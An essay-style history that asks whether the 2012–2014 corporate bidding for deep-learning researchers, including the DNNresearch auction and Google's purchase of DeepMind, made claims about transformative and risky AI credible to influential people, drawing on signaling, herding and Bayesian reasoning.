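# The 2013–2014 Corporate Race for Deep-Learning Researchers and the Rise of Concern about AI Risk

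## The question and the background it needs

In early 2012, few people outside a handful of small institutes discussed the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control with catastrophic results. In January 2015, research directors at Google and Microsoft, the founders of the London company DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk all signed an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial. In the years between, Google, Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft competed for a few dozen specialists in deep learning, a way of training computer programs on examples, and Google bought DeepMind. The question is whether the sums that companies paid for researchers did more than any single technical result to make claims about very powerful AI believable to influential people.

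In this history, "AI risk" means the danger that people will lose control of AI systems. The term excludes job losses, bias and deliberate misuse.

### From small institutes to an open letter

Concern about AI risk is much older than 2012. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. But few organisations had formed around the idea. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in 2000, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were the key funders of work on the subject in those years, which had close ties to transhumanism, the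 movement that hopes to enhance human beings through technology.

As late as mid-2014, according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, fewer than five people worked full-time on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* explains that the charity evaluator GiveWell already knew the arguments about AI risk when it looked into the subject, and that it began by asking why mainstream computer scientists had engaged with them so little.

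The profession had paid a little attention to AI risk. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, held a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09. The 2009 edition of the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI.

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico for a conference, which Galef (2015) described in *AI Conference*. The open letter followed on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), counted over 70 early signatories, including Russell, Norvig, the president of AAAI and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The longer list in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for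 Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) adds Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three scientists most closely associated with deep learning. On 15 January, CSER (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for research on the subject. Fortune (2015) reported that by July, 37 research groups had shared $7 million in grants.

MIRI calls the conference the turning point. Its representative arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but found that the other guests quickly agreed that many challenges lay ahead. Several of the risk institutes were represented, so this agreement is a poor guide to opinion across the field. A signature on the letter is also weak evidence of alarm, though it is better evidence that the subject had become respectable. The text asks for AI systems that "do what we want them to do" and mentions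 neither superintelligence nor extinction, so a researcher who thought catastrophe far-fetched could easily sign it.

### Deep learning

A neural network is made of many simple units called "neurons". Each one takes in numbers, computes a weighted average of them and passes on a result. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The weights start at random. A programmer feeds in a picture of a "2", and an algorithm strengthens the connections that push towards the right answer and weakens those that push away from it. After enough pictures, the network can usually recognise a "2" that was not among them. The algorithm, backpropagation, starts at the last layer and works backwards, calculating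 how each weight should change. Hinton and two colleagues popularised it in 1986.

Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It disappointed people for about twenty years, and most vision researchers preferred to design their systems by hand. A leading conference once rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the ground that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes that rejection and explains the long disappointment by saying that deep networks needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation. In 1998 LeCun described a document-reading network with seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights. The network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built at the University of Toronto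 in 2012 had eight layers and 60 million weights, with few differences in basic design.

In deep learning, the programmer writes no rules about the task, so the same procedure can work for photographs, speech or games. Performance tends to improve with more data and computing power, both of which money can buy.

### The ImageNet result of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million labelled photographs. Entrants in its annual contest trained their programs on roughly 1.2 million of these, in 1,000 categories, and then used the programs to label new images. The usual score was the "top-5 error", the share of test images for which the correct label was missing from a program's five best guesses.

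ImageNet (2012) lists an error of 15.3% for the Toronto network and 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The winning version was trained with extra images from an earlier ImageNet release; with only the supplied images, the error was 16.4%, still almost ten points ahead. Toronto gained this lead by changing the method. The best entries from Tokyo, Oxford and a joint Xerox and INRIA team all relied on hand-designed image features and finished within one percentage point of each other, and the 2011 winner had barely improved on the 2010 result.

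Training took five to six days on two graphics processors that Nvidia sold for video games. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their experiments suggested further gains were possible "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". For readers in the field, that was probably the most important sentence in the paper, and the prediction held up. In 2015 Microsoft reported an error of 4.94%, better than people do on the same task, and that year's winning entry reached 3.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft beats Google, Intel, Tencent, and Qualcomm in image recognition competition*.

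To someone outside the field, though, the 2012 program only sorted photographs. It had no goals, took no actions, and didn't look like a machine that might resist control.

### DeepMind's Atari paper of 2013

The second result looked more like what people feared. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) described a program that learned to play 1980s video games from the picture on the screen. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, guided by a reward, in this case the game score. The reward may arrive thousands of time steps after the action that earned it, and it doesn't identify that action.

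The program estimated a quantity $Q(s,a)$: the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ (a joystick move) in situation $s$ (the recent screens). The best possible estimate satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the situation that follows, $a'$ any action available there, and $\gamma$ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. In words, a move is worth the points it earns now plus the discounted value of the best move available next. A neural network took in the last four frames, shrunk and turned to grey, and put out one estimate for each possible action. Training adjusted the weights to close the gap between the two sides of the equation.

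At first the program chose its moves at random, but over the first million frames it shifted to choosing them mostly from its own estimates. It stored the last million frames of play and trained on random samples from them, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and learning from them in order can leave a network stuck with a poor strategy.

Mnih and colleagues tried seven games with the same network and almost the same settings. The program normally looked at every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders it looked at every third because the blinking lasers would otherwise have been invisible. It beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. It averaged 168 points on Breakout against the human's 31, 470 on Enduro against 368, and 20 on Pong against −3. On Beam Rider it got a little over half the human score. It did much worse on the other three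 games, which require strategies over longer stretches of time, with about a sixth of the human score on Space Invaders, a tenth on Q\*bert and 6% on Seaquest. The "expert" standard was modest, since the human score was the median after around two hours' practice on each game.

A single program that learned several games from raw pixels was still new. TD-Gammon had used reinforcement learning to reach a superhuman level at backgammon about twenty years earlier. Attempts to apply its method to chess, Go and checkers had been less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. The Atari program was evidence against that conclusion. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the step from pixels to actions a major achievement, and dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

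### Attention, belief and what people believed

Salience is how much attention an issue gets. Credibility is how far people think a claim could be true and deserves a serious answer. One can exist without the other. *The Terminator* made runaway machines familiar to a huge audience in 1984, but thirty years later computer scientists still gave the arguments about them little attention. A burst of headlines about AI in 2014 would therefore show that the issue was salient, but not whether people found the claims credible.

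It also matters which of three claims people found credible. The first is that AI is commercially valuable, because it improves search results or sorts photographs. The second is that AI may become transformative, changing society as much as the industrial revolution did. This includes AI that matches or exceeds human ability in general. The third is that AI is dangerous, which does not follow from the second, because a person can expect transformative AI to turn out well.

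MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (29 January 2014) argued that companies would not spend so heavily on talent unless they expected a powerful edge. Within a few lines, it concluded that perhaps it was time to wonder what the first owner of a "true AI" would do with it. Bengio, interviewed for the article, told readers not to worry, because industry wanted to apply machine learning to its own tasks and those efforts were "still far from" AI. He accepted that the spending was rational but denied that it implied anything transformative.

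The question is about the beliefs of elites, meaning the leading scientists, technology executives, major donors, senior officials and editors whose opinions influence funding, policy or press coverage.

### Four explanations

According to the spending explanation, visible corporate spending on researchers made claims about transformative AI credible to elites, because people who cannot judge a machine-learning paper can still understand a price. Google bought the small company that Hinton and two students had set up (University of Toronto, *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google*, 2013), and ten months later it bought DeepMind for a reported $400–500 million (AFP, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). Such a purchase, in which the buyer wants the staff more than the products or revenue, is called an acqui-hire. The talent race is the wider competition from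 December 2012 to the end of 2014 to hire deep-learning researchers or buy their companies.

The main rival explanation is that a technical result raised concern about AI risk directly, without the corporate race. In *Diary of a Doomer*, the AI researcher David Krueger recalls that learning about deep learning cut his estimate of the time to "Real AI" from at least a century to a couple of decades in a single afternoon. His account of that afternoon doesn't involve corporate money. But Krueger was a student who already thought AI would be the most important event in history, and a technical result may affect a busy executive differently.

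Another possibility is that a written argument persuaded people, above all *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. MIRI noted in 2015 that Musk, Bill Gates and the investor Sam Altman all readily cited it. Academics engaged with it too, including Brundage (2015), who reviewed it in the journal *Futures* under the title *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

The last possibility is that some people had private contact with AI laboratories and learned before the public what researchers expected. Such channels existed early. Shane Legg, for example, received a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute before he co-founded DeepMind.

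The explanations lead to different expectations about the record:

| Main cause | Order of events | Reasons people would give | Who would come round first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Concern rises after well-publicised deals, above all that of January 2014 | The sums, and what the buyers must believe | Executives, investors and editors who follow deals and cannot judge the research |
| A technical result | Concern rises after late 2012 or December 2013, whether or not a deal follows | What the programs could do | Machine-learning researchers |
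| A written argument | Little change before mid-2014, then a rise | Arguments about goals and control, often with the book's title | Readers of such books: philosophers, scientists in other fields, donors |
| Private contact | Concern starts before the public deals, at a different date for each person | Conversations with researchers, or work seen inside a laboratory | Investors in the laboratories and friends of their founders |

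Dates alone cannot show what caused the concern. The Atari paper and the DeepMind purchase came less than two months apart, so a person who became worried in the spring of 2014 fits either of the first two rows. The ImageNet result may also have led companies to spend and, separately, led scientists to worry, in which case concern would have followed the deals without being caused by them. Or the causes may have worked together, for example if DeepMind's price led an investor to read Bostrom's book. The most useful evidence comes from people who knew the technical work before the deals but changed their view only afterwards, and from people who named the money among their reasons.

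### Dates, December 2012 to December 2015

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's ImageNet paper appears at a conference in Lake Tahoe | Krizhevsky and colleagues |
| 12 March 2013 | The University of Toronto announces Google's purchase of DNNresearch, Hinton's company | University of Toronto |
| September 2013 | Facebook creates a deep-learning group | MIT Technology Review |
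| December 2013 | DeepMind publishes the Atari paper | Mnih and colleagues |
| 26 January 2014 | Google announces the purchase of DeepMind | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| July–September 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 22–24 October 2014 | Musk calls AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" at a symposium | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race | *Timeline of AI safety* |
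| 2–5 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds its conference in Puerto Rico | Galef |
| 11 January 2015 | CSER announces the open letter | CSER |
| 15 January 2015 | CSER announces Musk's $10 million for research | CSER |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates states concern about superintelligence on Reddit | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 11 December 2015 | Musk, Altman and others announce OpenAI | *Timeline of AI safety* |

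## What corporate spending can tell an outsider about AI

The spending explanation assumes that outsiders who saw Google pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a company without a product took heavy spending on AI researchers as evidence about AI. They would have reasoned, roughly, that technology companies know more about AI than outsiders do and spend heavily only on what they believe in.

Both premises are partly true, but "evidence about AI" is vague. A purchase can be good evidence that deep learning will make money without being much evidence about whether AI will transform society within a few decades.

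### What the companies knew

Companies had commercial information that outsiders lacked. Google began its Brain project on neural networks in 2011. According to High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, the team started with a few product groups. When one of them solved a problem it had previously failed to solve, other groups heard about it and asked for help. The first speech products using the method came out in 2012, as Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* notes. Google also had many people who could read the research. A month before the DeepMind purchase, Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company employed between 5% and 50% of the world's leading experts in machine learning.

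None of this gave a company much insight into when machines would match people. In February 2014, Yann LeCun, Facebook's new head of AI research, said he expected machines to rival human intelligence eventually, but he compared research to speeding along a highway in thick fog, unaware that the highway is a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end (Piatetsky, 2014, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*). He said that earlier methods, including neural nets, had led to wild optimism and then a backlash, and he thought the same might happen to deep learning. He also rejected the "singularity", the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, because a curve that will soon flatten can feel exponential at first.

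Andrew Ng, the chief scientist at Baidu, was more dismissive. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015, he said current AI was "creating tons of value" but saw no realistic path from it to a machine that turns evil, which he thought might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He argued that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had processed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people.

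Employees of AI companies have reasons to sound reassuring, so an outsider should discount their reassurances somewhat. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis thought that AI could be "world changing". But two of the most senior scientists who informed the companies doubted that transformative AI was near, and anyone who trusts the companies because they are well informed has to give those doubts some weight.

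### When spending reveals belief

Economists have a standard account of how an action can reveal what someone knows. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell good applicants from bad ones before hiring. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Reaching education level $y$ costs the less productive workers $y$, in money and effort, and the more productive workers only $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everybody else.

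A less productive worker does better without the education if $1 > 2 - y^*$. A more productive worker does better with it if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when $y^*$ is between 1 and 2. The employer can then identify the productive workers by their education, even though studying doesn't make them more productive in this example. If education cost everyone the same, all workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

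Signaling depends on the signal costing less for those who have the hidden quality. Spence adds in a footnote that a characteristic may meet this condition for one kind of ability and not for another. Corporate hiring in 2013 and 2014 had the same limitation. A company that expected deep learning to fail would have considered Hinton's salary a waste, so paying it distinguished companies that believed in deep learning's commercial value from those that doubted it. But a company that expected transformative AI and one that wanted better photo search could both gain from hiring him at the same price, so the payment gave an outsider little help in telling them apart. Safety terms are better evidence of this difference than price, because a buyer who thinks the danger is imaginary sees them only as a nuisance.

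Spence's signallers need not know that they are signalling, so it doesn't matter that Google didn't disclose the price of DeepMind, as long as outsiders heard a figure. Outsiders could learn nothing from bids that stayed hidden, such as those for Hinton's company at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) later made those bids widely known.

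Another difference from the job market is that Spence's employer finds out how productive each new worker is and corrects any mistaken belief about education before the next round of hiring. People who took spending as a sign of AI's commercial value could check this in a similar way within a few years, by looking at products. But in 2014 nobody could check whether companies that spent heavily tended to be right about AI decades in advance.

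### Other reasons for a high price

Price is an unreliable measure even of companies' belief in deep learning's commercial value, partly because experts were scarce. Bengio estimated that there were about 50 deep-learning experts in the world, many of them still graduate students, and that DeepMind employed about a dozen. At the low end of the reported price for DeepMind, Google paid about $33 million for each of the dozen. New experts take years to train, so a modest rise in what companies hoped to earn from deep learning could push pay up a great deal. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, compared the salaries to those of first-year professional quarterbacks, who earn so much because few people can do the job and every team wants one.

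The machine-learning researcher Mikio Braun reasoned the same way within days of the sale. In *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*, Braun (2014) was astonished by the rumoured $500 million but decided it was probably justified, since perhaps a few hundred people worldwide had mastered the technology at that level and the deal might secure 50 of them. He still thought it "a long shot" that DeepMind was closer to "solving AI" than other researchers, and considered its Atari demonstration close to the published state of the art. He could therefore accept the price without changing his view of how near real AI was. He also recalled that WhizBang! Labs in the late 1990s and BIOwulf in the early 2000s had hired many bright researchers with the promise of interesting work, and that such companies had often closed within a few years.

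A company may also buy people to keep them from a rival. Braun and his correspondents wondered, half seriously, whether Google wanted to stop Facebook from getting all three authors of Torch, a popular machine-learning library, one of whom worked at DeepMind. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, show how this motive can lead a firm to make a purchase that loses money on its own terms. In their model two rivals learn of a start-up one after the other, and neither competes with it. Its staff may suit a buyer well or badly. Let $\Pi$ be each rival's profit if neither buys, $\pi$ the start-up's profit on its own, $\Pi^L$ the profit (before paying the price) of a buyer whom the staff suit badly, and $\underline{\Pi}$ the profit left to a firm whose rival buys staff who suit it well. If the chance that they suit the rival is $\lambda$, a badly suited firm that moves first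 should still buy when

$$\lambda\,(\Pi - \underline{\Pi}) \;>\; (\Pi + \pi) - \Pi^L$$

The left side is the loss the firm can expect if it leaves the start-up to its rival, and the right side is the value the purchase destroys. Suppose the start-up is worth 10 on its own but would add only 4 to the buyer's profit, so the purchase destroys 6. If there is a 40% chance that the rival would otherwise buy it and cost the firm 30, the expected loss is 12, which is more than 6, so buying makes sense. The buyer could license a patent to a rival who could use it better, but it can't license a researcher, so the talent stays where it is less useful.

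DeepMind fits this model only loosely. Benkert and colleagues expect less hoarding when rivals bid at the same time or the start-up can bargain hard, and people at the December 2013 workshop told Braun that Google and Facebook were both interested in the company. But a few strong competitors are enough to create the motive to hoard, and the market for deep-learning talent had them.

Buyers can also overpay. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The average guess at the value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, because the winner was usually someone who had guessed high. Companies seem to overbid too. In *Overpaying in Corporate Takeovers*, a study of 96 acquisitions from 1974 to 1983, the winning premium was on average larger than the gain the market expected from the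 takeover. *The Hubris Hypothesis* (2017) also reports strong evidence of overbidding in takeover contests. The winner's curse is weaker when an asset is worth different amounts to different buyers, which is partly true of a team of researchers. Still, a winning price is a poor guide to what the whole industry believed, since it comes from one of the most optimistic bidders.

The sum was not large for Google either. Google (2014) reported holding $58.72 billion in cash and securities in the results it published four days after announcing the purchase. The reported price was less than 1% of that, and under three days' revenue. Google's *Form 10-K* for 2014 lists its purchases of Nest, a maker of thermostats, for $2.6 billion, the home-camera company Dropcam for $517 million and the satellite company Skybox for $478 million. It does not name DeepMind, which was presumably among the other deals,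 worth $1.47 billion together. Since Google paid about as much for a home-camera company, a price of $500 million does not show that it expected a technology to remake the world.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an outsider ought to change a belief on seeing a heavy bid. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

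where $H$ is the claim and $E$ is the bid. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times likelier the bid is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Nobody measured what people believed in 2014.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that deep learning will be profitable. Suppose also that a company has an 80% chance of bidding heavily for researchers if it will be profitable, and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so if the company does bid heavily, the outsider's odds should rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%.

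Now suppose the outsider gives a prior of 10% to the claim that transformative AI will arrive within decades, and that companies respond only to profit. If transformative AI is coming, deep learning will probably be profitable, say with a chance of 85%. If it isn't coming, the chance is still 46% (the figure that keeps the overall chance at 50%). The chance of a heavy bid is then $0.85 \times 0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.71$ if transformative AI is coming and about 0.48 if it isn't, so a ratio of about 1.5 is reasonable. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, and the outsider's belief should rise from 10% to about 14%.

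More bidders help only if they bring more information:

| What the outsider sees | Deep learning will be profitable (prior 50%) | Transformative AI within decades (prior 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| One heavy bid | 80% | 14% |
| Four bids, each based on separate evidence about the claim in question | over 99% | 36% |
| Four bids, each based on separate evidence about profit alone | over 99% | 17% |
| One bid and three companies that copy it | about 80% | about 14% |

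The 36% comes from multiplying by 1.5 four times, which is valid only if each company has independent information about transformative AI. If companies know only about profits, the outsider's estimate should not exceed 17%, however many companies bid, because 17% is what someone already certain of the profits should believe. LeCun's and Ng's remarks suggest that 17% is closer to the right estimate.

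An outsider should also allow for newspapers reporting the company that pays, and rarely the ones that looked and declined. If four companies each have an independent 20% chance of bidding heavily on a technology that will never be profitable, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them will. News that some company has paid a fortune therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7, even as evidence that the technology will be profitable, and should raise a 50% belief to 63%.

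### Bidders who copy one another

Two papers from 1992 explain why sensible people may copy one another and leave observers with very little information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, which may be wrong. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's tip. It cancels her own, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have done so whatever her tip, so her choice gives the third person no new information, and he faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up in A, though their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

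*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a point at which people follow those before them regardless of their own information. In its basic model, each person gets a private signal about whether to adopt something, sees what everyone earlier chose, and flips a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. If private signals are right 70% of the time, the paper's formulas give a 96% chance that a cascade has begun by the time four people have chosen. About a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice. An observer usually learns nothing more from the fourth adopter than from the first two.

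The talent race also involved roughly four companies. Facebook set up its deep-learning group six months after Google bought Hinton's company, a timing that fits equally well with Facebook copying Google and with both companies reading the same ImageNet paper. One of Braun's readers predicted that Google's rivals would now fear missing out. Managers may also imitate each other for the sake of their reputations, an explanation that both 1992 papers credit to earlier work by Scharfstein and Stein. Investors seem to have moved together as well. In 2016 Fortune reported that venture capitalists who had not known what deep learning was five years earlier were now wary of start-ups without it.

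The companies were probably not in a pure cascade, because they had their own research staff and product tests, and the size of a bid reveals more than a yes or no. But they were certainly watching each other, so an outsider who counted Google, Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft as four independent pieces of evidence was overcounting.

### Why spending might have persuaded people anyway

The analysis above covers what outsiders should have concluded, whereas the spending explanation is about what they did conclude. There is good reason to think that people read too much into evidence of this kind. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) found that people revise their beliefs too much when evidence is weak and too little when it is strong. This held in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and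 financial markets. A heavy bid is weak evidence about transformative AI. Someone who gave it the same weight as the evidence about profit, using a ratio of 4 instead of 1.5, would raise their probability from 10% to 31%.

Other research mostly agrees. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which people overreact when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, conditions that fit AI in 2014. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), participants reacted too little to information when inferring a hidden state of affairs and too much when using the same information to forecast an outcome. An editor might therefore have made too little of the DeepMind price when judging what Google's managers believed, and too much of it when predicting what machines would do by 2040. None of these researchers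 studied technology executives or donors, so the likely direction of the error is clearer than its size.

Spending may also have made people more willing to voice concern about AI without changing how likely they thought transformative AI was. Someone who already gave it a 10% chance had enough reason to worry, but may have kept quiet for fear of sounding like a crank. GiveWell was puzzled early on that mainstream computer scientists engaged so little with the arguments, which shows how much the subject's standing mattered. After January 2014, such a person could point out that Google had just paid a large sum for a company that wanted to build general AI. Even Braun, who knew that Microsoft, Yahoo and Google had invested in machine learning for years, felt that the big acquisitions and Mark Zuckerberg's appearance at a research conference "take it all to the next level somehow".

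This second possibility is more plausible because it doesn't require well-informed people to make an elementary mistake. It also gives spending a smaller role. If spending only made the subject respectable, the belief itself came from somewhere else, such as a book, a friend in a laboratory or a program that learned to play Breakout.

### What would show that people made the inference

An influential person who mentioned the sums in 2014 or 2015 did not necessarily infer anything from them about transformative AI. An investor who read about DeepMind and went looking for AI start-ups had drawn a commercial conclusion, but may not have thought about human-level machines at all. If a journalist made the inference in print, readers could have encountered it, but they did not necessarily accept it. Later recollections deserve less trust because AI spending has since become so famous that people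 may add it to their accounts in hindsight.

Comparisons between deals would help too. When Google bought Hinton's company, it gained the researchers who had produced the most important result in the field. DeepMind's team was less proven, but its purchase price made headlines. If price persuaded people, they should have reacted far more to the DeepMind deal. People who had invested in DeepMind or knew its founders are poor test cases, because they didn't have to rely on news reports to learn what Google thought of the company.

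If corporate spending raised concern about AI by making the subject respectable, the evidence would look different. The best evidence would be someone with a record of private concern who spoke publicly only after the deals, or a funder who had rejected the subject and later cited corporate investment as a reason to reconsider. An advocate who answered ridicule by pointing to Google's spending would also count. Someone who explained their concern at length without mentioning money would be evidence against the spending explanation. One such omission would prove little, because people rarely list everything that influenced them, but it would be hard to explain away if nearly everyone who spoke out did the same.

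## The hiring race in company records and later accounts

In March 2013 Google announced that it had bought DNNresearch, the first purchase of the talent race, but did not disclose the price. AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) described the startup as specialising in getting machines to understand what people are trying to say. It quoted Hinton as "betting on Google's team to be the epicenter of future breakthroughs" and mentioned no other buyers. Most of what historians know about the bidding comes from Hinton and from people at the companies who talked to the journalist Cade Metz years later.

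### The auction of DNNresearch

Days after the ImageNet paper came out in the autumn of 2012, Baidu researcher Kai Yu emailed Hinton, whom he knew from a workshop on neural networks. According to Metz, a Baidu vice-president then offered $12 million for Hinton and his students, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, to work there for a few years. Other companies were calling Hinton too. He asked Baidu whether he could seek other offers before accepting, and Baidu agreed.

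Hinton said in a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, that he had needed several million dollars to make sure that his son, who has learning difficulties, would never become homeless. He couldn't earn that as an academic, and an online course he had taught to make money had earned him nothing. So he and his students set up a company in order to sell it. It had three employees, no product and no plan to make one, and its website showed only its name.

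The company existed because technology firms pay far more to buy a business than to hire its staff. Hinton explained this in a conversation with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of the recording, quotes him as saying of acquisition money and salary money that "one's 10 times bigger than the other".

Accounts differ on who suggested an auction. In Metz's version, a Toronto lawyer told Hinton that he could hire a professional negotiator, who might anger the buyers, or hold an auction. But in *Machine Learning*, a series of recorded interviews, Hinton told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell that the idea came from the chair of his university department, an expert on auctions. The chair reasoned that Hinton had many interested buyers and no idea what the work was worth. Both people may have given the same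 advice. The two accounts agree on the four bidders, the minimum raise and the final price. Hinton is a main source for both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the sources were independent, though Metz also reports recollections from the buyers' side, including Yu's.

The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old company that few people had heard of. The auction took place in December 2012 at Lake Tahoe, during the same annual conference, then called NIPS. Hinton ran the auction by email from his hotel room. Each new bid had to raise the price by at least $1 million, and the auction ended if no other company topped it within an hour. Hinton did not tell the bidders who the others were. Microsoft objected that the bids were going to his Gmail account, where Google could in principle read them, but in the end both Microsoft and Hinton trusted Google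 not to look.

DeepMind offered its own shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Microsoft left as the price approached $20 million, came back, and left for good at about $22 million. At $24 million, an executive in Beijing took over Baidu's bidding from Yu. Baidu and Google carried on, usually answering in the last minute or two of the hour, and Hinton cut the interval to 30 minutes. Close to midnight, with the price at $44 million, he paused the auction to sleep. Having decided to sell to Google, he emailed the bidders the next day to say that the auction was over.

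Google's bidders thought Hinton was joking, because the price was still rising. He told Mitchell that $44 million "seemed like as much money as anybody could possibly want". An equal third would have been almost $15 million, well above the several million he needed for his son. After that, he cared more about where he would work. He had spent the summer of 2012 at Google with Dean and had liked the group. *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025) describes him as a "64-year-old intern" that summer. He also had a back injury that kept him from flying, so he could not easily have worked in China. Metz writes that Hinton later admitted he had wanted to end up at Google all along.

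### What the bids reveal about the bidders

In an ordinary auction with rising bids, the price stops rising when the second-highest bidder drops out, so the final price indicates what that bidder would pay and only the minimum the winner would pay. Hinton stopped this auction while two companies were still competing. The last bids rose by $1 million at a time and no company had a reason to outbid itself, so one of the two had presumably offered $44 million and the other $43 million. The winner's curse, in which the most optimistic bidder overpays, is therefore less of a worry here than in most takeovers, because a second company had bid almost as much. Google might also have paid much more if the bidding had continued.

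| Bidder | How far it went | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Dropped out early | Offered shares, and could not match the cash of much larger companies |
| Microsoft | About $22 million | Already employed deep-learning specialists, so may have needed the group less |
| Baidu | At least $43 million | Had reason to expect that Hinton would choose an American company |
| Google | At least $43 million; bought the company for $44 million | Hinton stopped the bidding, so its limit is unknown |

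Baidu may have been less enthusiastic than its later bids suggest. Yu had guessed that Hinton would go to Google, or at least to another American company, because of his back trouble. A bidder that expects to lose risks less by bidding high, and a high bid makes its rival pay more. Still, Hinton could have accepted any of Baidu's offers, so making them would have been reckless if the company thought deep learning was worthless.

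Microsoft's researchers knew the field well, and the company stopped bidding at half the final price. An outsider can conclude from such different bids for the same three people that these well-informed companies all expected deep learning to be useful, but not that any of them had a reliable way to value it.

The auction did change minds inside Baidu. Yu believed that bidding against the American companies had taught his superiors how important deep learning would become. This is a small-scale example of the spending explanation, since senior people took a claim more seriously after they saw what others would pay. But the claim was that deep learning would matter to Baidu's business, and Baidu's managers, unlike the public, saw the rival bids as they came in. The bidding stayed secret for years. On the flight to Beijing after the conference, Yu stood for hours talking about deep learning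 with Li Deng of Microsoft, who had also played a part in the auction, but neither man would admit that his company had been involved. When asked in 2017 who had bid, Hinton replied that he had signed contracts with Microsoft, Baidu and Google promising never to reveal whom he had talked to. He did not mention DeepMind.

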